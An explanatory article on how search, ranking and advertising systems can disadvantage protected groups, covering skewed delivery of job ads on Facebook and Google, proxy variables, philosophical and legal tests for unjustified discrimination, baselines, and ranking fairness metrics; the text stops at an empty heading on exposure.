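# Unjustified Bias Against Protected Groups in Search, Ranking and Advertising Systems

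## What are these systems, and who counts as a protected group?

Search engines, social media feeds, hiring sites and online advertising platforms choose the few items each person sees from far more than anyone could look through. AI assistants do the same when they answer a question with a short list of products, lenders or job candidates. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability, and the law restricts treating people unequally because of that trait. Researchers, regulators and courts ask whether these systems treat protected groups unequally without good reason, either in what they show members of those groups or in how they rank them.

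In November 2019 Dolese Bros., a construction supply company in Oklahoma, ran a video ad on Facebook to recruit truck drivers. The company had no preference for men, and it bought the ad through a portal that did not let employers choose an audience by sex, age or race. Facebook had opened the portal that year to settle lawsuits by civil rights groups. After the ad had run for ten days, more than 20,000 people had seen it, and 87% of them were men, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers*.

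Dolese's targeting may explain some of that gap, because the company aimed the ad at people with interests related to the work, and more men than women may have such interests. The campaign group Global Witness came closer to isolating Facebook's role by advertising real vacancies there without targeting either sex. Men were 96% of the people who saw its ad for mechanics, and women were 95% of those who saw its ad for nursery nurses. After further tests in several countries, the Dutch human rights institute concluded in February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated by sex in showing job ads, as MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* recounts.

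The advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, which is called targeting. The platform then chooses which of those people see it, which is called ad delivery.

### From candidates to a ranked list

Roughly the same process produces a feed, a page of search results and a list of job applicants. Meta's *SilverTorch* (2026) describes how it works for posts and videos on the company's apps. When someone opens an app, the system turns data about that person's interests into a string of numbers and looks for items with similar numbers. It drops items that are in the wrong language, unavailable in the person's country or against the content rules. In under 100 milliseconds, this cuts millions of items down to thousands of candidates. During this stage, a model also estimates how likely the person is to like, share or comment on each candidate, and combines those estimates into one score. The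 remaining candidates go to a final ranking stage, which sets their order.

A search engine chooses what to show largely from the query, much as a feed uses a person's past interests. A hiring site uses the recruiter's search in the same way, but the items it ranks are people.

The score predicts behaviour, and somebody has to decide which behaviour counts. Suppose a site gives one point for a like and five for a comment. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.15. A second post, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment, scores 0.19 and ranks first. If the site cuts the value of a comment to two points, the scores become 0.12 and 0.10 and the order reverses, although nothing about the posts or the reader has changed.

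Sorting then discards the size of the gaps between scores. Two applicants with scores of 0.80 and 0.79 come first and second, just as they would with 0.80 and 0.30. This matters because people mostly start at the top of a list and stop early. Travel agents in the 1980s worked from ranked lists of flights, a few to a screen, and booked 90% of their tickets from the first screen, according to a figure cited in *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996). An item's exposure is the share of attention it can expect from its position. A group whose members score only slightly lower on average can end up with much less exposure.

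### The ad auction

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram starts by choosing a budget, an audience and a goal, such as clicks or app installations. The advertiser can define the audience by age, place or interests, or upload a list of existing customers and ask for people who resemble them. Instagram narrows these options for ads about jobs, housing and credit. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the company also uses the goal to decide who gets the ad, so an ad meant to get installations goes to people who are more likely to install the app.

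The platform does the rest. Each time there is room to show a person an ad, it gathers the ads whose targeting includes that person and holds an auction among them. The field is large: Meta (2024) put it at tens of millions of ads, which a first stage reduces to a few thousand before larger models choose the ones to show. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

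**Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The bid is the amount offered for the result the advertiser wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this particular person will produce that result. The quality score reflects factors such as how often viewers hide the ad and whether its wording is sensational.

Suppose an employer bids 4 for a click on a job ad, Meta's model predicts a 2% chance that a particular person will click, and the ad's quality score is 0.02. The ad's total value is 4 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.10. A shop bids 10, but its ad has a predicted click chance of only 0.5% and a quality score of 0.01, so its total value is 10 × 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.06. The employer wins with the lower bid. For another person, the model might predict a 0.5% chance of a click on the job ad as well. The job ad's total then falls to 0.04,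 and if the shop's stays at 0.06, that person sees the shop's ad, even though the employer made no distinction between the two people. If the predictions are lower for women than for men, the same calculation keeps the job ad away from women. Such predictions are one of several causes of uneven delivery.

Meta usually chooses the bid on the advertiser's behalf. Under the simplest option in Meta's *Bid Strategy*, it raises the bid as needed to get results. An advertiser can set a ceiling, but Meta still chooses the bid beneath it. Imana and colleagues report that this automatic bidding is the general practice, that Meta's models control all three terms of the formula, and that the advertiser sees none of them. Meta's Advantage+ tools also automate the choice of audience and the division of the budget. Targeting is then hard to distinguish from delivery, because the platform does both.

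Google also sells display ads by auction, and its *About the Display Network ad auction* lists bids, campaign goals and a quality score as the basis of the ranking. The choice of goal can affect who sees an ad, as a government agency in one US state found on Google Search. The agency was advertising a website with help for small businesses and wanted an audience that was half men and half women. It ran two campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024 with the same text, keywords and daily budget. The only difference was that it told Google to maximise clicks in the first and "conversions", meaning further clicks within the website, in the second. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found that men accounted for 55% of the first campaign's views and just under 49% of the second's, counting only users whom Google had labelled male or female. The second campaign showed no consistent lean from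 week to week. The agency had not chosen between men and women in either campaign. Corpus and Koenecke could not establish why the results differed, but they suspect that men's higher rate of clicking on the ad contributed.

Those percentages are shares of impressions, which count how often a platform shows an ad. Reach counts how many different people see it. A thousand impressions can mean a thousand people who each saw an ad once, or a hundred who each saw it ten times. A campaign can therefore split its impressions evenly between two groups and still reach many more people in one than in the other. This matters for job ads because seeing a vacancy for the first time helps a job seeker far more than seeing it for the tenth.

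These systems are black boxes to outsiders, who can observe their inputs and outputs but not their inner workings. For example, an advertiser can change the picture in an ad and see how the audience changes. But even the outputs were only partly visible in Facebook's 2019 reports to advertisers, which broke down an ad's audience by age and sex but not by race.

### Protected groups and proxies

Which traits the law protects depends on the country and on the area of life, such as work or housing. France's rights authority, the Défenseur des droits (2025), describes discrimination at work as unfavourable treatment based on a legally protected criterion, such as sex, age or origin, either in access to a job or within one. The US Fair Housing Act covers race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin and having children in the household. The US federal law on age discrimination in employment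 protects only people aged 40 and over.

The law protects the trait, so the disadvantaged group does not have to be a minority or historically excluded. Sex was the protected trait both when women missed out on the ad for mechanics and when men missed out on the ad for nursery nurses.

These lists omit some groups that matter in practice, as well as some kinds of ad. Corpus and Koenecke describe a Californian campaign that advertised a food benefit but reached too few Spanish speakers. They note that US discrimination law does not cover ads for public services, although missing one can harm a family as much as missing a job ad.

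A platform can sort people by a protected trait without holding any record of it, because other data, called proxies, can predict the trait. For example, a postcode can predict race, and an interest in trucking can predict sex. After the 2019 settlement, Facebook stopped using age, sex, postcode and some other profile fields when it built audiences for job ads from an advertiser's list of people. Researchers at Northeastern University and the nonprofit group Upturn tested the new version with two lists, one of more than 11,000 Facebook employees and one of more than 11,000 random Americans. They asked Facebook to find similar people for each list and showed both audiences the same general job ad. ProPublica reported that the audience built from the employee list was 88% men, compared with 54% for the other audience. Half of the employee-based audience lived in California, where Facebook has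 its headquarters, compared with 2% of the other. Removing the fields had made little difference, because much of the remaining profile data correlates with being a young man who works in technology.

### Lost opportunities and demeaning portrayals

In the cases so far, the harm is a lost opportunity. A woman who would have liked to drive a truck for Dolese, for example, never learned of the job. Researchers call this allocative harm because it concerns how a system distributes something of value, such as a job opening, a loan offer or a place near the top of a recruiter's list.

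Systems can also harm people by how they portray them. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney showed that Google's AdSense service was more likely to deliver ads for criminal arrest records with Black names than with white ones. Such an ad suggests to anyone who looks up a name that the person may have been arrested, even though it doesn't directly deprive the person of anything. This is usually called representational harm, a term that also covers results that reduce a group to a stereotype. It can lead to a lost opportunity if, for example, an employer who is hiring looks up the name. The two harms still require different evidence, because counting how many women saw a job ad can reveal a lost opportunity, but counting viewers may not reveal an insulting result that every group sees equally often.

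These systems also affect people in different ways. Job applicants, sellers and landlords appear in rankings, and they get less attention when they are ranked low. People who search may get worse or more stereotyped results because of who they are or which group they are asking about. People who are shown ads, or who would have been, are the least likely to notice anything wrong, since they can't see the ads they weren't shown. Advertisers can lose out as well. The Muslim Public Affairs Council, a US advocacy group, advertised a student programme in Washington to which more women than men apply, and learned from ProPublica that 73% of the people its ad was reaching were men.

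### Three sources of bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper predates Google, but its account of where bias in computer systems comes from is still used. Their leading example is the software behind those travel agents' screens. American Airlines and United Airlines owned the two dominant reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, and in the 1980s rival airlines complained about them to the US Justice Department. The software ranked flights by sensible criteria such as travel time, but it also favoured journeys on a single airline. If a passenger flew from Phoenix to New York on American and then on to London, American's own flight to London would appear above a British carrier's, even though the passenger had to change planes in New York either way. Foreign airlines with few flights inside the United States therefore appeared lower in the list, on screens that agents seldom opened.

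The paper distinguishes three sources of such bias:

- **Pre-existing bias** comes from society, or from the people who commission and build a system, and is there before the system is. A hiring tool that learns from the past choices of recruiters who preferred men will carry that preference on.
- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the machinery or from the way designers turn a human question into a calculation. The small screen of the reservation systems is Friedman and Nissenbaum's example. Because it could hold only a few flights, any rule that regularly put some airlines on later screens did them serious damage.
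- **Emergent bias** appears only in use, usually because the users or the society around them have changed since the design. A relevance model fitted to the habits of a site's first users, most of them young, may serve older people badly once they join.

The sources can combine. In the example, a rule that favoured some airlines did more damage because the screen was small. The rule harmed companies, so the paper covers more than bias against protected groups.

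"Bias" also has a neutral sense. Friedman and Nissenbaum observe that the word can simply mean a slant, so that a shopper is "biased" against damaged fruit. Statisticians call an estimate biased if its average over many repetitions would be too high or too low. Search engineers use "position bias" for people's habit of clicking on whatever is at the top. These neutral uses persist because researchers must be able to measure a systematic deviation before deciding whether it is wrong.

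Friedman and Nissenbaum reserve the word "bias" for systems that discriminate both systematically and unfairly. A credit program that marks down people with ethnic surnames does both. One that marks down people who repeatedly failed to pay their bills is systematic but has a reasonable ground, and a random glitch that spoils one applicant's file is unfair to that applicant but not systematic. They also exclude a timing error that made American Patriot missiles less accurate the longer they ran. The error was systematic and contributed to 28 deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, but it did not involve unfairness. By the same reasoning, the 55% share of views that went to men in the state agency's campaign is a bias in the neutral sense, and it is an unjustified bias only if it has no accepted moral or legal ground.

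## When is a difference between groups unjustified?

The same gap between groups can be harmless in one setting and unlawful in another. In the first of three invented cases, a shop advertises bodybuilding supplements to adults of both sexes, and 80% of the people who see the ad are men. In the second, a haulage firm advertises for truck drivers, also to both sexes, and again 80% of the viewers are men. In the third, someone searches for pictures of a "CEO", and 80% of the people in the results are men. In each case, the system prioritised what it expected users to click, and nobody at the company set out to favour men.

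In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) use "bias" in its neutral sense, so a system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. They argue that some statistical bias is harmless and some is useful. Statisticians may prefer an estimate that is slightly off on average because it varies less in small samples. A developer might also introduce statistical bias deliberately, for a moral reason. For example, they might train a program that allocates healthcare on data that reflect how care should be distributed, because accurate data would perpetuate an unfair pattern.

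All three cases deviate from an even split between the sexes. That matters only if an even or nearly even split is the right standard. Philosophers and courts have proposed several ways to decide whether it is.

### Harm, disrespect and demeaning messages

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts from a morally neutral definition, in which to discriminate is to disadvantage someone because of a trait. Philosophers disagree about what makes some discrimination wrong.

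Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is unjustified because it leaves its victims worse off, which matters more when they belong to a group that is already badly off. The harm also accumulates, since thousands of refusals to hire members of a group keep the whole group behind. Critics object that each employer adds so little to this pattern that it would make no difference if one stopped. That objection is weaker against a large platform, because a single delivery system determines who sees a very large number of ads.

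A second objection is that discrimination can be wrong even when it seems to do no lasting harm. If a man fires a woman because she is a woman, but she never learns the reason and soon finds a better-paid job, many people would still say that he wronged her. Benjamin Eidelson's explanation is that people discriminate wrongfully when they fail to give someone's interests the weight they give to other people's. In his view, the fault lies in how the man made his decision, so it doesn't require hatred and remains even if things turn out well for her.

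Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when what it publicly expresses demeans people. An act demeans people when it marks them as having lower worth and comes from someone with power over them. Firing a woman for her sex carries that message because of how employers have treated women in the past, whereas firing her for the number of syllables in her surname would be absurd but not demeaning. Critics doubt that a message can be wrong by itself, and give the example of a tourist who says a slur without knowing what it means and without hurting anyone.

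The supplement ad is more or less acceptable under all three accounts. Women who miss it lose very little, a company that looks for likely buyers isn't discounting anyone's interests, and it is hard to see the targeting as insulting. Someone who holds the harm account might worry if women gradually learned from such ads that strength sports were not for them, but this effect would need evidence.

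These accounts disagree about the job ad. The case against it is strongest on Lippert-Rasmussen's account, because women lose the chance to apply, which adds to their existing disadvantages at work. On Eidelson's account, the answer depends on what people knew. The model has no attitudes, and the employer never counted anyone's sex against them, but the platform's managers can be criticized once they learn that their system keeps vacancies from women and give that fact no weight. Sophia Moreau goes further and treats this kind of inattention as negligence, which she considers a failure to regard the people affected as equals. Eidelson resists this extension. He thinks indirect discrimination is not the same kind of moral wrong as direct discrimination, although the law may still have good reasons to ban it.

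On Hellman's account, a notice reading "men only" would demean women, but a delivery decision that nobody sees has little public meaning. Hellman argues separately that neutral-looking rules can compound an earlier injustice. If discrimination kept a minority out of good schools, for example, an employer who selects by schooling adds to the harm. Whether the job ad is wrong in this way depends on why fewer women were likely to click.

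For the picture search, the order is reversed, and Hellman's account explains the complaint better than the other two. Nobody loses a job because of a page of photographs, and nobody weighed and discounted a particular woman's interests. Any harm comes slowly, by shaping what people expect of a leader. But the page is public, and its message that leaders are men is easy to understand. It is unclear, though, whom the page disadvantages, and without a disadvantage the case may not fit the neutral definition.

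According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moreau holds that discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in several ways, including by keeping a group in a lower social position and by denying its members goods they need to participate fully in society. On this view, the job ad could be wrong because it denies access to work, and the picture search could be wrong because it supports a stereotype. Some critics reply that the first wrong is really a case of the second, because losing access to work matters so much only when it lowers people's standing.

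The accounts also differ on cases in which men lose out, such as the ad for nursery nurses that reached almost no men. If discrimination is worst when it hurts those who are already worst off, this case is less serious than one in which a job ad reaches almost no women. If what matters is that sex shapes how people treat each other across many areas of life, the two cases are alike. Sex discrimination law mostly takes the second view.

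### Direct discrimination

Before applying any test, a court must decide whether the law covers the activity. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US statute on employment discrimination, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing. The EU's Directive 2006/54 covers sex discrimination in access to jobs, training, pay and occupational pensions. None of these laws is likely to cover the supplement ad or the picture search, because neither withholds a job or a home. Some laws on consumer services have a broader scope. The employment laws would be more likely to cover the picture search if it ran on a recruitment site, where the people in the results are applicants.

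The legal tests therefore matter most for the job ad. Under the directive, direct discrimination (disparate treatment in US law) means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of sex. If the platform's model used sex as an input and lowered women's scores because of it, the case would be fairly simple. It is harder if the model uses only browsing and click data.

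A common way to settle such cases is to ask whether the woman would have seen the ad if she had been a man. The philosopher Lily Hu has pointed out that this requires a choice about what else to hold constant. If the imaginary man has exactly the woman's browsing history, the model gives both the same score, so sex made no difference. If he instead has the history that a man in her position would probably have had, with more videos about trucks, his score rises and he sees the ad. To choose between these comparisons, one must first decide whether a disadvantage that comes through browsing history counts as a disadvantage because of sex.

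Proxies raise a similar problem. If a model used data that matched sex perfectly, it would treat people exactly as if it had used sex, even though sex appeared nowhere in the program. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that this is a third kind of discrimination, distinct from direct and indirect discrimination. Real proxies are less exact, and lawyers usually deal with them through the law on indirect discrimination.

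An employer in the EU can't normally excuse direct sex discrimination by showing that it was good for business. But according to a report published by the European Commission, EU law permits even direct distinctions by age where they are objectively necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it.

### Indirect discrimination in the United States

The American doctrine of disparate impact comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers at a power station in North Carolina only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. When it dropped that policy, it began to require a high school diploma for a transfer out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, it also introduced two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work outside Labor.

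The rules applied to everyone, but 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, federal officials had found that 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included these two, compared with 6% of Black candidates. The Court accepted that the company, which had offered to pay two-thirds of the cost of high school classes for its workers, might have meant no harm. It still ruled against the requirements because they had no demonstrated connection with the work. The company had never properly studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted performance, and white employees who had neither were doing well in the departments concerned. The Court said employers could still test applicants, provided that the tests "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

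Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Dept. of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), the justices confirmed that the doctrine also applies to housing, and described a test with three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between protected groups, or predictably will.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. In employment cases this is called business necessity.
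3. The claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same interest with less discriminatory effect. This is a less discriminatory alternative.

A woman who never saw the haulage firm's ad would begin with the 80% figure, but she would need more than that. The Court requires claimants to identify the policy that caused the gap, so that defendants don't answer for disparities they did not create. She would have to show that the gap came from ranking by predicted clicks, rather than from the firm's targeting or a shortage of women using the app that week. The defendant would then explain why it needed to rank by clicks. If that explanation succeeded, she could propose an alternative, such as ranking by how likely a qualified driver is to complete an application.

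The Court also said that the doctrine exists to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", and that judges must leave firms free to make ordinary business decisions, including practical ones about profit. The standard for age is looser still, since an employer can defend a practice by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age.

### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

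The EU test begins similarly. Under Directive 2006/54, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one sex at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Another directive applies the same test to religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

Filling vacancies at a reasonable cost is a legitimate aim for the haulage firm. Ranking by predicted clicks is appropriate only if it helps achieve that aim, so it matters whether the people who click are suitable drivers. It is necessary only if it would be hard to replace with a method that achieves the same aim and disadvantages women less.

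The two tests are similar but assign the burden of proof differently. In the United States, the claimant has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas under the EU directive the defendant has to prove necessity as part of the justification. This could matter a great deal in a case against a platform, because an outsider who can't examine a delivery system will struggle to show how its engineers could have built it differently. The EU wording also covers a practice that "would put" one sex at a disadvantage, so a claimant does not always need statistics showing that harm has already occurred.

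### The click-prediction defence

Platforms have a serious defence, which is that they only predict what each user will click. They have to choose among the available ads somehow, and most people would rather see ones that interest them. Advertisers benefit too. Suppose that 3% of men and 1% of women would click on the haulage firm's ad, and that the firm can afford to show it to 10,000 people. If 8,000 of them are men, it can expect 260 clicks. If half are men, it can expect 200. An even split would therefore give a small employer almost a quarter fewer clicks for the same money.

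Women who don't see the ad see something else in its place, probably something they are more likely to want. A good model also uses more information than a person's sex, so it can show the ad to a woman who has been reading about truck licences and not to a man who has no interest in driving. If the predictions are accurate, the platform can say that the skew comes from users' own choices and that removing it would override them.

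Koene (2017), describing a British research project on search engines and recommender systems, used the phrase "non-operationally justified bias". The phrase allows for bias that a system needs to do its job, and delivery skew can be defended as bias of this kind. The defence succeeds for the supplement ad because the shop wants buyers, and interest in the product is nearly all that makes someone a suitable viewer.

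The first of three difficulties with the job ad is that clicks may reflect past exclusion. If haulage firms turned women away for decades, fewer women will have friends in the trade or think of it as a job for them, and fewer will click. The prediction can be perfectly accurate and still pass the old exclusion on. Hellman's idea of compounding injustice applies here, as does the Court's statement in *Griggs* that a neutral practice may not "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination. The argument is limited, though, because people also differ in their interests for reasons that involve no injustice, and we can't tell from a click which reason lies behind it.

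A prediction can be accurate and still be unlawful. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging an individual by the average of their group, usually because better information is expensive or unavailable. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a public employer that required women to pay more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The employer lost even though the average was correct. The majority reasoned that even a true generalization about a group is not enough to disqualify a person whom it does not fit, and many of the women would die earlier than the average man.

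Chief Justice Burger, joined by Justice Rehnquist, disagreed. He wrote that insurers had used separate tables for men and women since at least 1843 and had repeatedly confirmed that they were valid. He argued that because an employer can't know in advance when a given worker will die, it was rational to rely on the best evidence available. Platforms defend their systems with much the same argument.

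The haulage example shows what the majority was worried about. With an even split, 50 women would have clicked on the ad, but under the skewed delivery only 20 did. The other 30 would have been interested but never saw the vacancy, largely because of how other women behaved. The defence can correctly reply that moving the ad towards women would have lost the firm 90 clicks from men to gain those 30. But under *Manhart*, an employer can't use that net loss of clicks to justify sorting people by sex. *Manhart* does not settle the case of a model that sorts people by their own past behaviour, where a court would have to apply the tests for indirect discrimination.

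Those tests expose a remaining difficulty, that being interested in a job is different from being qualified for it. Someone who clicks on a job ad may be unable to do the job, and a well-qualified person may not click because nothing in the picture suggests that the firm wants people like her. Whether ranking by clicks is justified depends largely on how one describes the defendant's aim. If the aim is to get as many clicks as possible, ranking by clicks is necessary almost by definition. If the aim is to hire good drivers, a click is only a rough sign of what the employer wants, much as the diploma was for Duke Power. Under *Inclusive Communities*, a platform would have some latitude to choose the first description, while the reasoning in *Griggs* favours the second. Danks and London describe a related puzzle, in which sex is correlated with a trait that matters for a job but is hard to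 measure. They leave open whether it would be acceptable to use sex as a stand-in for that trait.

A familiar example in the philosophy of discrimination is a restaurant owner who refuses to hire staff of a certain race because his customers are racist and would stop coming. Even if he is right about his customers, and race therefore affects his profits, the refusal still looks like discrimination. The comparison fits a hiring site better than it fits the job ad. A site that ranks applicants by how likely recruiters are to click on them may likewise be passing on the recruiters' prejudices. But when a platform predicts that women won't click on a job ad, it relies on the preferences of women themselves.

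The image search for CEOs falls somewhere in between. If users click on photographs of men because they expect a CEO to be a man, the engine is serving them well by its own measure. But that measure doesn't include the effect on the women left out of the results, and users may be satisfied with results that give them a false impression of who CEOs are.

### Equal opportunity and equal outcomes

Another objection is to the whole idea of indirect discrimination. US President Donald Trump set it out in Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which starts from the principle that equal treatment guarantees "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes", and that the law should treat people as individuals rather than as parts of a group. On this view, disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" wherever groups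 fare differently, even if everyone had the same chance. The order argues that employers then protect themselves by monitoring and adjusting the racial make-up of their workforce, so a law meant to stop discrimination ends up requiring it. Employers also give up useful tests that might produce a gap, which prevents job seekers from finding the work that suits them best.

Some judges have supported parts of this argument. In a dissent in *Inclusive Communities*, Justice Thomas wrote that Title VII forbids only decisions made "because of" a protected trait, and that *Griggs* has no basis in the statute. The majority upheld the doctrine but feared that a careless version of it would push companies towards quotas. Eidelson's view that indirect discrimination is not the same moral wrong as direct discrimination also supports the argument, although he defends the legal ban as a way to open opportunities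 to groups that have had fewer of them.

The main reply is that the order describes a stricter doctrine than the one courts apply. A gap between groups does not alone establish liability, because the claimant must show what caused it and the defendant can justify it. Some senators raised the same fear in 1964, warning that Title VII would force employers to hire unqualified people. In *Griggs*, the Court answered that the Act does not require anyone to prefer a less qualified candidate, and that job qualifications should be the deciding factor. Duke Power, the employer in that case, lost because its requirements did not measure whether people were qualified for the job.

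*Griggs* also addresses what opportunity means. The Court cited the fable of a fox and a stork who are offered milk in the same vessel, although only one can drink from it. Both receive the same offer, but the Court held that Congress wanted a vessel that every job seeker could use. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) applies this point to housing. Landlords' rules on credit checks or the number of occupants can shut out protected groups without any intent to discriminate, and a law that prohibited only intentional discrimination would not cover them.

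The order contrasts opportunity with outcome. In the delivery of job ads, who gets hired is an outcome, but seeing the vacancy is part of the opportunity, because a woman who never learns of a job has no chance to compete for it. A defender of the order could answer that an ad is only a prompt and that she was free to look on the firm's website. This is a fair point about a large employer whose vacancies are easy to find, but it is weaker for a small firm that relies on social media to recruit.

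The order's own principle that the law must treat people as individuals is also hard to reconcile with some forms of click prediction. Under that principle, a platform should not withhold an ad from a woman because other women ignored it. The majority in *Manhart* relied on almost the same principle.

The objection is strongest when applied to the choice of remedy. To even out the audience of a job ad, a platform may have to estimate each user's sex and take it into account, and doing the same for race would raise harder constitutional questions. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court preferred remedies that remove the offending practice without using race. The executive order makes enforcement of disparate impact rules a low priority for federal agencies, and the US housing department, HUD (2026), has proposed deleting its own rules on the subject, but neither step repeals the statutes.

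### Equal to what?

People who agree on the legal test can still disagree about the baseline, meaning the group make-up they would expect if nothing were wrong. In the haulage example, 20% of the people who saw the ad were women. The table compares that figure with several possible baselines, using invented numbers.

| Baseline | Women's share | How the ad's 20% compares |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the area | 51% | Far too low |
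| People eligible to see the ad | 50% | Far too low |
| People who would click if they saw it | 25% | Slightly low |
| People with a truck licence | 10% | Too high |
| People who would have a licence if the trade had always welcomed women | Unknown | Unknown |

The eligible audience is the usual baseline for measuring delivery skew, because it separates the platform's choices from the advertiser's. If the haulage firm had aimed its ad at an audience that was already 80% male, the platform would have added nothing to the gap. But the eligible audience for a job ad usually includes many people who could not do the job, so a skew relative to this baseline doesn't prove that the delivery was unjustified.

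Comparing the audience with qualified people seems fairer to the employer, but it requires a sound measure of qualification. If the judges in *Griggs* had counted only workers with diplomas as qualified, the diploma rule would have excluded no qualified person and the disparity would have disappeared. Instead, they first compared Black and white men in general, found a large gap, and only then asked the company to show that the diploma mattered. Similarly, a truck licence is a real requirement if the firm needs someone to start immediately, but less so if it trains its new drivers.

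The people interested in an ad are a weaker baseline when the ad is for an opportunity, such as a job. If a platform uses predicted clicks both to measure interest and to deliver the ad, the audience will roughly match the baseline regardless of why people click. This problem hardly matters for the supplement ad.

The last row of the table is about the world as it should be. Danks and London note that in the United States, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, both far from their share of the population. Neither figure proves that something is morally wrong, but Danks and London suggest that the shortage of women in aerospace engineering may be the stronger sign of discrimination, since women, unlike men, have historically faced it at work. They add that how jobs ought to be distributed is a question of values, which no technical method can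 answer.

This choice is hard to avoid in the picture search. Suppose that 30% of CEOs in the user's country are women. Results with 20% women would exaggerate the imbalance, and few people would defend them except by saying that users click on them. Results with 30% would be accurate, and would suit someone writing about who runs companies today. Results with 50% would suit someone who needs an illustration for a careers leaflet and doesn't want to discourage girls, but they would give the first user a false impression. Both users type "CEO", so the engine can't distinguish them by the query alone.

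Sometimes it is unclear which result favours the protected group. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Texas housing department had approved tax credits for 49.7% of the homes proposed in areas with very few white residents, but only 37.4% of those proposed in almost entirely white areas. A fair housing group argued that this kept Black families out of the suburbs. But funding more homes in the suburbs would have meant fewer new homes in poor city neighbourhoods, and the Court found it hard to say that either choice was discriminatory in general. Job ads seldom raise this problem, because showing a vacancy to more women clearly helps women who want the job.

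## How is fairness in a ranking measured?

Once people agree on a baseline, such as half women, they can easily check a list of new hires against it. A ranking is harder to judge because it doesn't accept or reject anyone, but the people near the top get most of the attention. Researchers have therefore developed measures that take position into account.

### Why yes-or-no measures fall short

Researchers designed most measures of algorithmic fairness for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. One of them, equal opportunity, compares how often the system approves people in each group who would repay. A ranking has no approvals to compare. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an item with a predicted 60% chance of a click. That item comes first if every other item scores lower and last if every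 other item scores 70%, so the prediction alone doesn't show where the system ranked it.

One way around this is to choose a cutoff and treat everyone above it as selected. An example from *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) shows the problem. A hiring site ranks six applicants for a software job by relevance, meaning the share of employers who would find each applicant suitable. The last column shows the estimated attention each position gets.

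| Rank | Applicant | Relevance | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.36 |

With a cutoff of three, the site selects every man and no women. With a cutoff of four, it selects every man and a third of the women, and with a cutoff of six it selects everyone, so the rates are equal. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) uses this difference in selection rates as one of its measures, but the cutoff has to be fixed first. Measuring at a single cutoff also ignores the order above it, although first place is worth much more than third.

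### Shares at every cutoff

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, check many cutoffs instead of one. They compare the protected group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share of the whole list:

**Gap(k) = | group members in the top k / k − group members in the list / length of the list |**

They then add up the gaps, giving more weight to those near the top, and divide by the largest total any ordering of the same people could produce. A score of 0 means the shares match at every cutoff, and 1 is the worst possible score.

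The six-person list is too short for cutoffs of 10 and 20, but the same calculation works at every position. Women make up half the list but none of the top three, so the gap is 50 percentage points at each of the first three positions, then falls to 25, 10 and 0. No order could produce larger gaps, so the list scores 1. A score of 0 is impossible because the first position holds only one person, which makes women's share there either 0% or 100%. With the weights in the table, the best possible score is 0.51.

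This score doesn't show which group is under-represented. Geyik and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, note that the version they used for LinkedIn's recruiter search gives the same result whether men or women are under-represented by a given amount. They recommend a separate measure, skew, to show the direction. Skew is the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top k results to its desired share, so a negative value means the group is under-represented.

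*Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) describes a looser rule, under which a list is fair unless the protected group is significantly under-represented at some cutoff. If a coin toss had decided the sex of the person in each position, the chance of no women in the top three would be 1 in 8. That is above the usual 5% significance threshold, so the list passes this test despite having the worst possible score on the other. A list of ten men followed by ten women would fail at fifth place, where the chance of no women falls to 1 in 32.

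### Exposure

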